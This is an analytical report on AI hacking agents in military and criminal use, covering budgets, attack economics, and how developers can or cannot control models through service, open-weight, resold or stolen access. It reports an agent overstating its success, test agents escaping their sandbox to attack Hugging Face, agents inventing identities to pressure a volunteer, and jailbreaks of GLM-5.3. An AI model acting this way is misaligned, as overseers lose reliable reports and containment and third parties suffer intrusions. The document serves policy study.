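Models have quickly become more reliable, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network every time. But its runs varied a lot in length. The fastest took about a third as long as the median, so a planner couldn't count on one finishing before the aircraft arrived. The model also faced no defenders, and its goal was to gain control of a network, which is easier to define than making one part of it fail at 2 a.m. An attacker could break in early and wait, but would then have to stay hidden, which was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests.

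It can be hard to tell whether a cyberattack worked. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the power went out, and President Trump attributed this to hacking. Otto reports that experts thought the physical strikes alone could plausibly explain it. Rudd has confirmed only that his command contributed "cyber effects and intelligence". Commanders know more than outsiders do, but they need to know within minutes whether an attack worked. An agent that overstates its success, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign, makes this much harder. A pilot who is wrongly told that the radar is off is in immediate danger, whereas an intelligence analyst can discover a false claim the next morning with little harm done.

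The US Army is giving its AI agents freedom gradually. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, describes a task force that Army Cyber Command set up in April. It trains agents for narrow jobs in an isolated test environment, has people check and retrain them, and only then lets them work on the Army's own network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that no agent had strayed yet and that the command was loosening their limits in steps. This seems a sensible way to build trust in agents that defend a network, but it only partly works for agents that attack one, because the Army can't rehearse on an enemy's network and may know too little about it to build a good copy.

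Military attacks also need a kind of legal review that spying does not. In an armed conflict, the law of war allows attacks only on military objectives, and forbids even those if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawyer therefore needs to know which system the attack will disable and whether a hospital depends on it. An agent chooses its route as it goes, so nobody can list in advance every machine it will touch. A military could instead approve limits, such as permitted networks, forbidden actions and points at which a person must decide. The 2025 espionage campaign had such decision points, but its operators could review an exploit in minutes. That is very little time for a legal review, and a longer one would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

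Public rules don't settle how much human control AI hacking tools need. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, requires commanders to keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it exempts cyber capabilities. Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, promised in a 2023 paper that its work would be accountable, precise and calibrated. Its commanders would find that promise harder to keep if they used an AI agent whose steps they couldn't foresee.

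### NotPetya

The most expensive known failure to limit an attack's spread happened in June 2017. Hackers from Russia's military intelligence service hijacked the updates of M.E.Doc, a program many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes, to send out destructive software that became known as NotPetya. It spread between machines on its own, using the leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue and passwords it collected along the way. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

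The infection could spread from an international company's office in Ukraine to the rest of its network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx lost more. Even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported an attack. The White House's estimate of $10 billion in total damage is rough, but the losses that companies reported add up to billions. Some analysts think Russia meant to punish anyone who did business in Ukraine, which would mean that part of the spread was deliberate. Either way, the attackers could not stop it after the first few hours.

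An AI agent could be more selective than NotPetya, which followed fixed rules and never checked whose computer it was destroying. An agent could examine the network it was in, recognise that it belonged to a Danish shipping company, and leave it alone. But agents don't always stay within the limits their operators set. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites the incident as proof of how capable the models have become. For a commander it is at least as much a warning, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A military would also have less control than a laboratory, since an agent deep inside an enemy network may have no safe way to receive an order to stop.

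### What the US military is buying

In September, Sutton said of commanders' requests for cyber operations, "The demand far exceeds the supply we have." Rudd told senators that his forces were ready but too few for the threat. In March, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubted that Cyber Command could support a war while stepping up its separate campaigns against foreign hackers. AI agents might relieve this shortage of skilled people. Sutton proposed in his testimony using AI first for lower-risk tasks so that experts can concentrate on the difficult ones.

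For the fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $20.5 billion for all its activities in cyberspace, up from about $15.1 billion. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, $7.7 billion of that is for operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. These totals pay for staff, defence and ordinary software as well as hacking. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the command's request for its main AI programme rose from $5 million to $138 million, which is still only about 3% of the command's total. On the offensive side, the money would help operators choose targets and plan missions faster, so they could carry out more missions. The command expects the programme to shrink again, to $47 million by 2030.

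The increase is smaller than the headline suggests, because Congress had already given Cyber Command $250 million for AI in a separate law in July 2025. Reporters disagree about how much the same law provided for offensive cyber work at the military command responsible for the Pacific. CyberScoop put the amount at $1 billion, while Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) put it at $1 million. Neither report links this money specifically to AI.

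Few contracts for automated hacking are public. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reports that Twenty, a company co-founded by former military hackers, signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in summer 2025. Its product helps military hackers automate breaking into networks. In June 2026 Twenty raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and its chief executive, Joseph Lin, told Axios that the founders had set out to "industrialize cyber warfare" (Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026)). A month later Cathedral, which builds AI tools for both attack and defence for the US military, raised $160 million (Constantin's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (2026)). These investments reflect what investors expect the military to buy. Twenty says it has contracts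 with the military and intelligence agencies but won't describe them, so actual spending could be well above the public figure.

The Army has been more open about defence. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that read data from sensors across the Army's networks and respond to intruders automatically. The Army received more than 100 proposals and in October chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

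Much of the military's reported use of AI does not involve hacking. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that the department used Anthropic's Claude to summarise large amounts of information for analysts and to plan logistics, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*. Anonymous sources said that this continued during American attacks on Iran, even after the Pentagon had banned the company's products in a dispute over how the military could use them. Reports that the military "used Claude in a war" may therefore refer only to this kind of work.

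Washington's plans give offensive cyber operations more prominence. In September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) described a forthcoming document under which officers would routinely plan cyberattacks alongside airstrikes. One contributor to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a collection of reactions from a British think tank, called the White House's 2026 strategy a major departure because it prioritises striking first over earlier approaches. That probably overstates the change, since the Pentagon was already confronting foreign hackers outside American networks under its 2023 strategy.

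Other governments publish less. Britain's 2025 defence review created a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command and promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", but that money is for connecting sensors to weapons of every kind, not specifically for hacking. China set up a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024 and does not say what it costs. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from the Chinese military's main research academy, treats spying on a network as preparation for attacking it, since the methods are largely the same. Russia and Israel say very little about their offensive hacking, so outsiders know about it mainly from operations such as Russia's NotPetya attack.

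### The argument that rivals will have them

American officials give one reason more than any other for buying these tools, which is that other countries will have them anyway. Sutton's testimony contains most of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Rival states have AI hacking tools or soon will.
2. Those tools will give them a real advantage in a conflict.
3. Defence alone cannot cancel that advantage, so a military needs offensive tools of its own.
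4. Whoever adopts the tools first gains a lead that others will struggle to close.

There is good evidence that rivals have such tools. Sutton cites a February 2026 Google report that hackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of their operations, and the attack on Taiwan's government came a few months later. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026)). But nearly all the known cases are espionage or theft, so they show that rivals can break in with AI's help but give little evidence of whether those rivals could disable something on command.

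How much advantage this would give them in a war is less clear. The largest recent test of cyberattacks in a war is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia has attacked Ukrainian networks throughout, but according to Sutton's own testimony, better defences stopped some of the most destructive attacks on the country's infrastructure. Defence has therefore worked better there than the argument implies, though AI may change that.

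The argument rests mostly on the claim that defence is not enough, which is the weakest of the four. An offensive tool can't fix a flaw in a water plant, but it could protect the plant indirectly by letting the military disrupt an attacker's servers or by deterring the attack. The evidence on deterrence is mixed. The United States has had one of the world's strongest hacking forces for years, but according to Sutton, China's hackers persisted even after they were discovered. However, China has not used its access to cause damage, perhaps partly because it fears retaliation.

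Moving first helps most if the lead lasts, but OpenAI had comparable models within months of Mythos Preview. Training people to use the tools takes longer than buying them, which is a fair reason to start early but a weaker reason to rush agents into attacks before anyone can predict how the agents will behave.

Booz Allen's report makes the same case more forcefully, urging the United States to build and keep "overmatch", a decisive advantage, in both attack and defence. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells these services, so it would profit if the government took its advice. Its test is still useful. The company had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic corporate network, and scored them from the network's logs instead of the models' reports of what they had done. All but one got in, and one completed every stage of an attack. An addendum with newer models has since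 revised the rankings. The results support the claim that rivals will have capable tools, but the company didn't test whether owning an offensive tool makes a country safer.

Escalation is the most serious objection. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that states break into each other's networks partly for defensive reasons, but the victims can't tell whether an intrusion is defensive, so they prepare for the worst. Agents that can enter many more networks would lead to many more of these ambiguous discoveries and leave less time to assess each one. The usual reply is that cyberattacks have rarely led to wider fighting. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) explains that gaining access takes a long time, the effects are uncertain, and the damage is usually limited. AI agents are already reducing the time it takes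 to gain access, so past restraint is now a less reliable guide to how states will respond.

Tools can also leak, as EternalBlue did. Software makers can fix the flaw behind a stolen exploit, but no fix exists for a stolen model, which could keep finding new flaws for whoever had it. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who worried that an enemy could attack defensive agents on the Army's own networks if it had "a bunch of agents roaming around" there. An offensive agent caught inside an enemy's network might also reveal its instructions and targets.

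Money spent on offensive operations could go to defence instead. The Pentagon's 2027 request already includes $12.1 billion for mostly defensive work, more than the $7.7 billion for operations, but that money mainly protects military systems, while Volt Typhoon went after civilian ones. *Defense Department to Spend $1 Billion on ‘Offensive Cyber Operations’*, from PYMNTS, reports that the 2025 law which raised offensive spending also cut funds for cyber defence. Defense One adds that the law's cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, would weaken the defences of rural hospitals. A model that finds flaws can be used for attack or defence, but a town whose water plant runs on unpatched software would probably benefit more from an engineer to install the fixes than from the military having another way into a Chinese network.

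## Why criminals want them, and whether they need the best ones

Criminals break into networks for money, so they care about how much an attempt is likely to earn after costs. A spy or a commander usually needs to get into one particular network, but a criminal can give up on a well-defended company and try another, so criminals have less need for a tool that can get in anywhere. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to let them work faster and on a larger scale.

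### What AI offers different criminals

Organised gangs make much of their money from extortion. Many use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, while others steal the files and threaten to publish them. These gangs already have skilled people, but those people can attack only a few companies at once, so AI mainly helps by letting each expert attack more victims. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, who used Claude to extract more than 2,100 digital keys to the cloud accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic said AI agents did "nearly all of the work" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). In another case, the hackers went from one stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

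Sellers of stolen access earn much less from each network. Half the offers that KELA counted in 2021 were for $1,000 or less, so a seller needs access to many companies and can't spend days on each one. Sanabria (2026) argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that there were always more easy targets than attackers with time for them. His example is the 2016 theft of data from Uber. The two thieves had more than 100,000 working logins and ranked the companies they could get into by popularity, but they had used only two sets of credentials before their arrest. An AI agent could have worked through far more of the list.

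AI can supply much of the skill that new criminals lack. In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without Claude. Three months earlier, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* had predicted that skilled criminals would sell AI tools as a service and that novices would improve "from a low base".

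By autumn 2026 a novice might not even need that service. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The attacker may have been an expert saving effort, but a beginner could have typed the same request.

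### When an attempt pays

An attempt makes money on average when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than its cost, *c*, divided by the payout, *V*, or *p* > *c* / *V*.

If a successful attack brings in $100,000, an attempt that uses $20,000 of skilled labour needs a 20% chance of success to break even. An attempt that costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, needs only a 0.17% chance, or one success in about 600 attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other payouts.

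| Payout | Chance needed at $20,000 an attempt | Chance needed at $168 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | never pays | 17% |
| $10,000 | never pays | 1.7% |
| $100,000 | 20% | 0.17% |
| $1 million | 2% | 0.017% |

The largest change is in the top two rows. Nobody would spend $20,000 of expert time to steal $10,000 from a dental practice, however bad its security, but an attack that costs $168 is worth trying. Cheap attacks therefore threaten small organisations that previously had too little money to justify an expert's time.

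These figures are illustrative. Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways, so a real attempt could easily cost more than $168. The $100,000 payout is an assumption, though a reasonable one for larger victims. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists on victims' behalf, reported an average payment of about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Only 23% of victims paid, so the average was about $87,000 per attack. A few very large payments raise the average payment, and companies that hire a negotiator are probably richer than most.

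Other costs of crime have not fallen as much. A gang still has to negotiate with its victims, launder the money and avoid arrest. It pays for negotiation and laundering only when an attack succeeds. If these take $30,000 of every $100,000, the chance of success needed to break even rises to 29% for skilled labour and 0.24% for AI, so the AI attempt still looks very cheap.

The risk of arrest makes more difference, because even a failed attempt can leave evidence. Suppose that each attempt carries a one-in-1,000 chance of arrest, and that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid it. That adds $1,000 to the cost of every attempt. The break-even chance of success rises only from 20% to 21% for skilled labour, but it rises about sevenfold, to 1.2%, for AI. A criminal who needed 600 attempts for one payout would have a 45% chance of arrest. Mass attacks therefore suit criminals who have little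 to fear from the police, such as those in countries that won't extradite them. For everyone else, a small increase in the chance of arrest would discourage AI attacks far more than attacks that rely on skilled labour.

### The 2025 extortion campaign

The best-known early case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. A single operator used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish the data unless each victim paid a ransom, with demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

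Besides helping with the break-ins, Claude decided which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. A gang would normally divide that work among several people, so even negotiation, which AI had seemed not to affect, took somewhat less work. The operator still had to collect the money without getting caught.

There is little doubt about AI's part in this campaign, since Anthropic could examine how the operator had used its model. It is harder to tell how much difference AI made. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid, and nobody knows how many of the 17 the operator could have attacked without Claude. Anthropic also chose the case because it was striking, and said in its September 2026 report that the cases it publishes are not typical misuse.

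### The rise in autumn 2026

A year later, national warnings had added to the evidence from single cases. On 24 November 2026, three officials at Britain's NCSC wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson reports that attackers were using software built for red teams together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Victims suffered anything from an outage to loss of control over a system.

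The NCSC probably has good grounds for thinking that the attackers used AI, because it drew on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors and one of the post's authors is an incident handler. But it did not say how many incidents there were. The number of AI-assisted attacks could also rise by more than the total number of attacks, because some of these criminals would have attacked anyway with older tools.

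Earlier reports give some grounds for this worry. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. The increase may have become visible only in the following three weeks, or existing attackers may have switched to AI faster than the total number of attacks was growing.

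Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received only 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September, so the rate rose roughly fivefold, from 10 a day in September to 52 a day in the first 16 days of October.

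This is good evidence that many more Japanese companies were reporting breaches, but weak evidence that AI was the reason, because the count doesn't record what tools the attackers used. *Double Trouble* first states that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but later says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI, and it gives no figure for AI's share. One successful attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to that kind of breach. A fivefold jump within weeks could therefore come from a few well-chosen attacks as easily as from a general increase. Some of October's cases may also have begun earlier, since companies report a breach when they discover it. The true total is higher, though, because the figures leave out banks and telephone companies.

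The FBI's warning of 5 December covers attacks worldwide, but press reports on it don't give the number of attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that attackers had used AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The bureau named no victims or suspects and announced no arrests. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, adds that the tools can automate every step from scanning a target to stealing its data. In 2025 the NCSC assessed that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. That forecast now seems to have underestimated automation, though many of the autumn's attacks were not very advanced.

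The FBI can link some of these attacks to AI more directly than Japan's regulator can, because it has published technical traces left by Artex, a tool that Chinese hackers allegedly used against the CIA and FBI. It is much harder to tell how many of the attacks were crimes for profit, because the bureau has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, and either could be behind a break-in at a police database.

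*Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security firms, which reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100% and blamed AI. Some said they were turning away clients. These firms investigate break-ins, so they know more than most about how attackers got in. But they also sell protection, and a firm turning customers away can't easily tell how much of its extra work comes from AI and how much from frightened customers calling sooner.

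Official counts could understate AI's share of cybercrime even while news reports exaggerate it. The FBI confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion that Americans lost to investment scams, about 7%, and said that the true figure could be higher (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). Many victims can't tell that a message came from a machine, and a company that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell whether the intruder used AI.

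### Whether criminals need the strongest models

Withholding the strongest models protects people from crime only if criminals can't do comparable damage with the models they already have. The British evidence is the main reason to suspect they can. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks was new, and that the attackers' software gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers did gain speed, persistence and low costs, which are most of what matters to a business that depends on profit per attempt.

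CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that many attackers were using older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. Criminals have also won large payouts without much sophistication. In 2024 the American payments company Change Healthcare paid a $22 million ransom after attackers used stolen login details to enter a system that did not require a second proof of identity. Even the strongest models tend to use easy methods when they are available. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

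Cheaper models have also improved quickly. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes tests by XBOW, a security company, of models a step below the best, including the open-weight GLM-5.2. By August these models could complete many moderately complex attacks, whereas six months earlier they would lose track during long ones. XBOW's Albert Ziegler said that with enough extra attempts they could outperform a stronger and more expensive model.

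His claim rests on the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose a strong model has a 50% chance of breaking into a network, and a weaker one has a 10% chance at a tenth of the price. For the price of one strong attempt, a criminal can run the weaker model ten times and will succeed at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). This assumes the attempts are independent, but ten runs of the same model may well fail for the same reason. It also assumes the weaker model has some chance of succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every time on Zero Energy. If a network is beyond a model's ability, running the model more often only gives the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

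So stronger models should matter most against well-defended targets, which some criminals do want to attack. In 2023 the Cl0p gang used a zero-day in MOVEit, a program that companies use to send files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Coveware estimated that the gang would earn $75 million to $100 million. Even if the zero-day had cost $1 million, that would have been less than $500 per victim. Most gangs had neither the money nor the experts for such an attack, and a model that could find such flaws cheaply would let more of them try.

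In May 2026 Google said it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker (O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’*). Google gave few details about the attackers or their target, so the case is better evidence of criminals' interest in zero-days than of what AI contributed.

But criminals may not need a restricted model even for zero-days. Otto reports that a Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to produce more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its Mythos-class models in this period, so the group presumably used a weaker one. Some of the finds may not be real zero-days, because models often report flaws that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic also does not say that the group was working for profit.

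Experts disagree about which models are driving the attacks. Forlini (2026), an article on the autumn wave, is headlined *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, while the NCSC points to cheap models. The disagreement may partly arise because the same model can fit both descriptions. An open-weight model from summer 2026 is cheap and well behind the best, but it is also new and more powerful than almost anything criminals had a year before. Resold access makes it even harder to tell which models are responsible, since it can give criminals a commercial company's better models as well as its older ones.

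The NCSC itself takes the strongest models seriously. On 1 December, a week after saying the autumn attacks were nothing new, it responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It said that progress in frontier models changed the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. The two posts are consistent, because the first describes what attackers had done with the tools they had and the second describes what they could do with better ones.

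This is also why the autumn record doesn't show whether withholding works. Criminals attacked weak targets with ordinary models while the strongest hacking functions were hard to get. They may not have needed anything better, or they may have wanted it but couldn't get it. Nobody can observe what they would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards.

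Withholding the strongest models probably protects some people much more than others. It helps banks and cloud providers with good security, as well as the many companies that depend on those providers. The gain is probably temporary. The Claude models used in the 2025 extortion campaign were among the strongest available at the time, and within about a year XBOW was finding serious hacking ability in much cheaper models. Even a delay of several months helps if defenders use it to fix flaws.

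A small clinic with unpatched software benefits very little from the delay, because the models that criminals already have can break into it. Good security practice would protect the clinic, but only if someone does the work. Fixes can also cause problems, and Johnson notes that a series of American outages in the autumn appeared to come partly from organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. The NCSC also found that AI-driven attacks are easy to detect for now, but this helps only organisations that monitor their systems. It warned that attacks could become harder to detect if future attack software is designed to prioritise stealth.

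## The forms of access and how much control each leaves

An agency or a gang that "has access" to a model may have a login that the company can cancel in seconds, or a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on machines the company doesn't control. Reports rarely specify the kind of access. These arrangements differ in who can see what the user does, who can set limits and who can switch the model off.

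### A service the company runs

Most customers, including governments, use a closed model through a service. The weights stay on computers that the company controls or has approved. Every request passes through those computers, so the company can keep records, block requests and close accounts.

A company can also change the rules for every user. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Anthropic said on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. The NSA had reportedly pressed AI companies to curb such research.

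The company's government can also cut users off, including its own intelligence agencies. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute that followed, until the administration lifted the restrictions.

Foreign governments are more exposed. In the RUSI commentary *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan points out that British defenders who rely on an outside company may have to send it source code and plans of sensitive systems, and could lose the service if prices, company policy or export rules change. Tuncdogan suggests a British platform that sends routine work to the best commercial models and secret work to models that Britain runs itself.

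### A copy on a government network

An agency can avoid some of the company's control by running the model on its own network. If the network is cut off from the internet, the company can't watch the requests, and the agency keeps the only records. The company can still rely on the contract and on whatever refusals it trained into the model. It can't easily take the model back, though it can decline to supply the next version.

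A "government version" of a model may still depend on its developer. In August 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to federal customers through a business service that meets the government's security rules for cloud software but is still run by OpenAI. Public accounts don't establish which arrangement the NSA has for Mythos, though the temporary loss of Mythos 5 suggests that the affected parts of the agency relied on access Anthropic could switch off.

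### Early access for testing

Developers also let governments test models before release. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access before a developer gives a qualifying model to other trusted partners. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do need its safeguards disabled. The British institute AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disabled the safeguards on American closed models for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For a few weeks, testers may therefore have a more permissive version than any ordinary customer. The company can end the access afterwards, but the testers will still know about any software flaws they found.

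Testing also carries risks. In August, AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. One agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

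### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model. Users gain privacy, since no data goes back to the developer, and can count on the model not changing or disappearing.

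They can also use it for work that a closed model refuses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Criminals would also find a model useful if it did work that closed models refuse.

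Z.ai tried a compromise with the next version, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company then released the weights under a licence that lets people use and change the model almost freely. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. But screening and monitoring work only if the person running the model uses them, which a criminal with a private copy won't do. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

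The training did not hold up well either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular similarly reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Better training might not have helped much, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however strong they are, as CAISI (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

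### Resold and stolen accounts

Some people use closed models through other people's accounts, or through accounts that a reseller opened under false names. Some of the attackers described in the NCSC's November 2026 warning had bought access this way.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the size of the market for resold access to AI models, but companies have described parts of it. In early 2025 Microsoft named four people it accused of belonging to a group that used stolen login details to get into customers' AI accounts and resell access, largely to people making banned images. In February 2026 Anthropic said that one reselling network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Many buyers may only want a service that isn't sold in their country.

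Resale weakens a company's control without ending it. The company still sees the requests and its filters still apply, but the requests come from the reseller's account, so the company may not know who is behind them. It can close the account, but the reseller can open another.

The main public case involving a restricted model is that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it and used it regularly for the next two weeks. The group backed up its account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

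The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had reached beyond one supplier's systems. The closest to official confirmation is a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which states that Anthropic reported that it had revoked the unauthorised access.

Anthropic had limited the model to a small number of organisations, but outsiders still gained access on the first day. Its statements suggest that it learned of this from journalists, so being able to see how people use a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice misuse. Because the outsiders did not have the model's weights, Anthropic could end their access once it knew.

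### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a rival does this without permission.

OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models since early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, which come from its own account records, or tell how much of a rival's ability came from the copying.

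Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to train on. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the copying of hacking skills. But a developer can still teach those skills directly, as Z.ai did by having GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments.

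A company that detects copying can close the accounts, but it cannot recover the answers already collected or control the model that someone trains on them.

### Theft of the weights

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the original, with no monitoring and no way for the company to switch it off. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed five levels of protection, defined by the attackers that each should stop:

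1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the states that are best at hacking
5. those states' highest-priority operations

Nevo and colleagues thought that companies would need years of work and help from governments to reach the top level.

The security that companies described in 2025 fell well short of that standard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. This is close to RAND's third level, though weaker on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended only the second level for a model that could give significant help with cyberattacks. These were plans and self-assessments, made before models could do what Mythos Preview can. The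 protections were least likely to stop the intelligence agencies with the most reason to want such a model.

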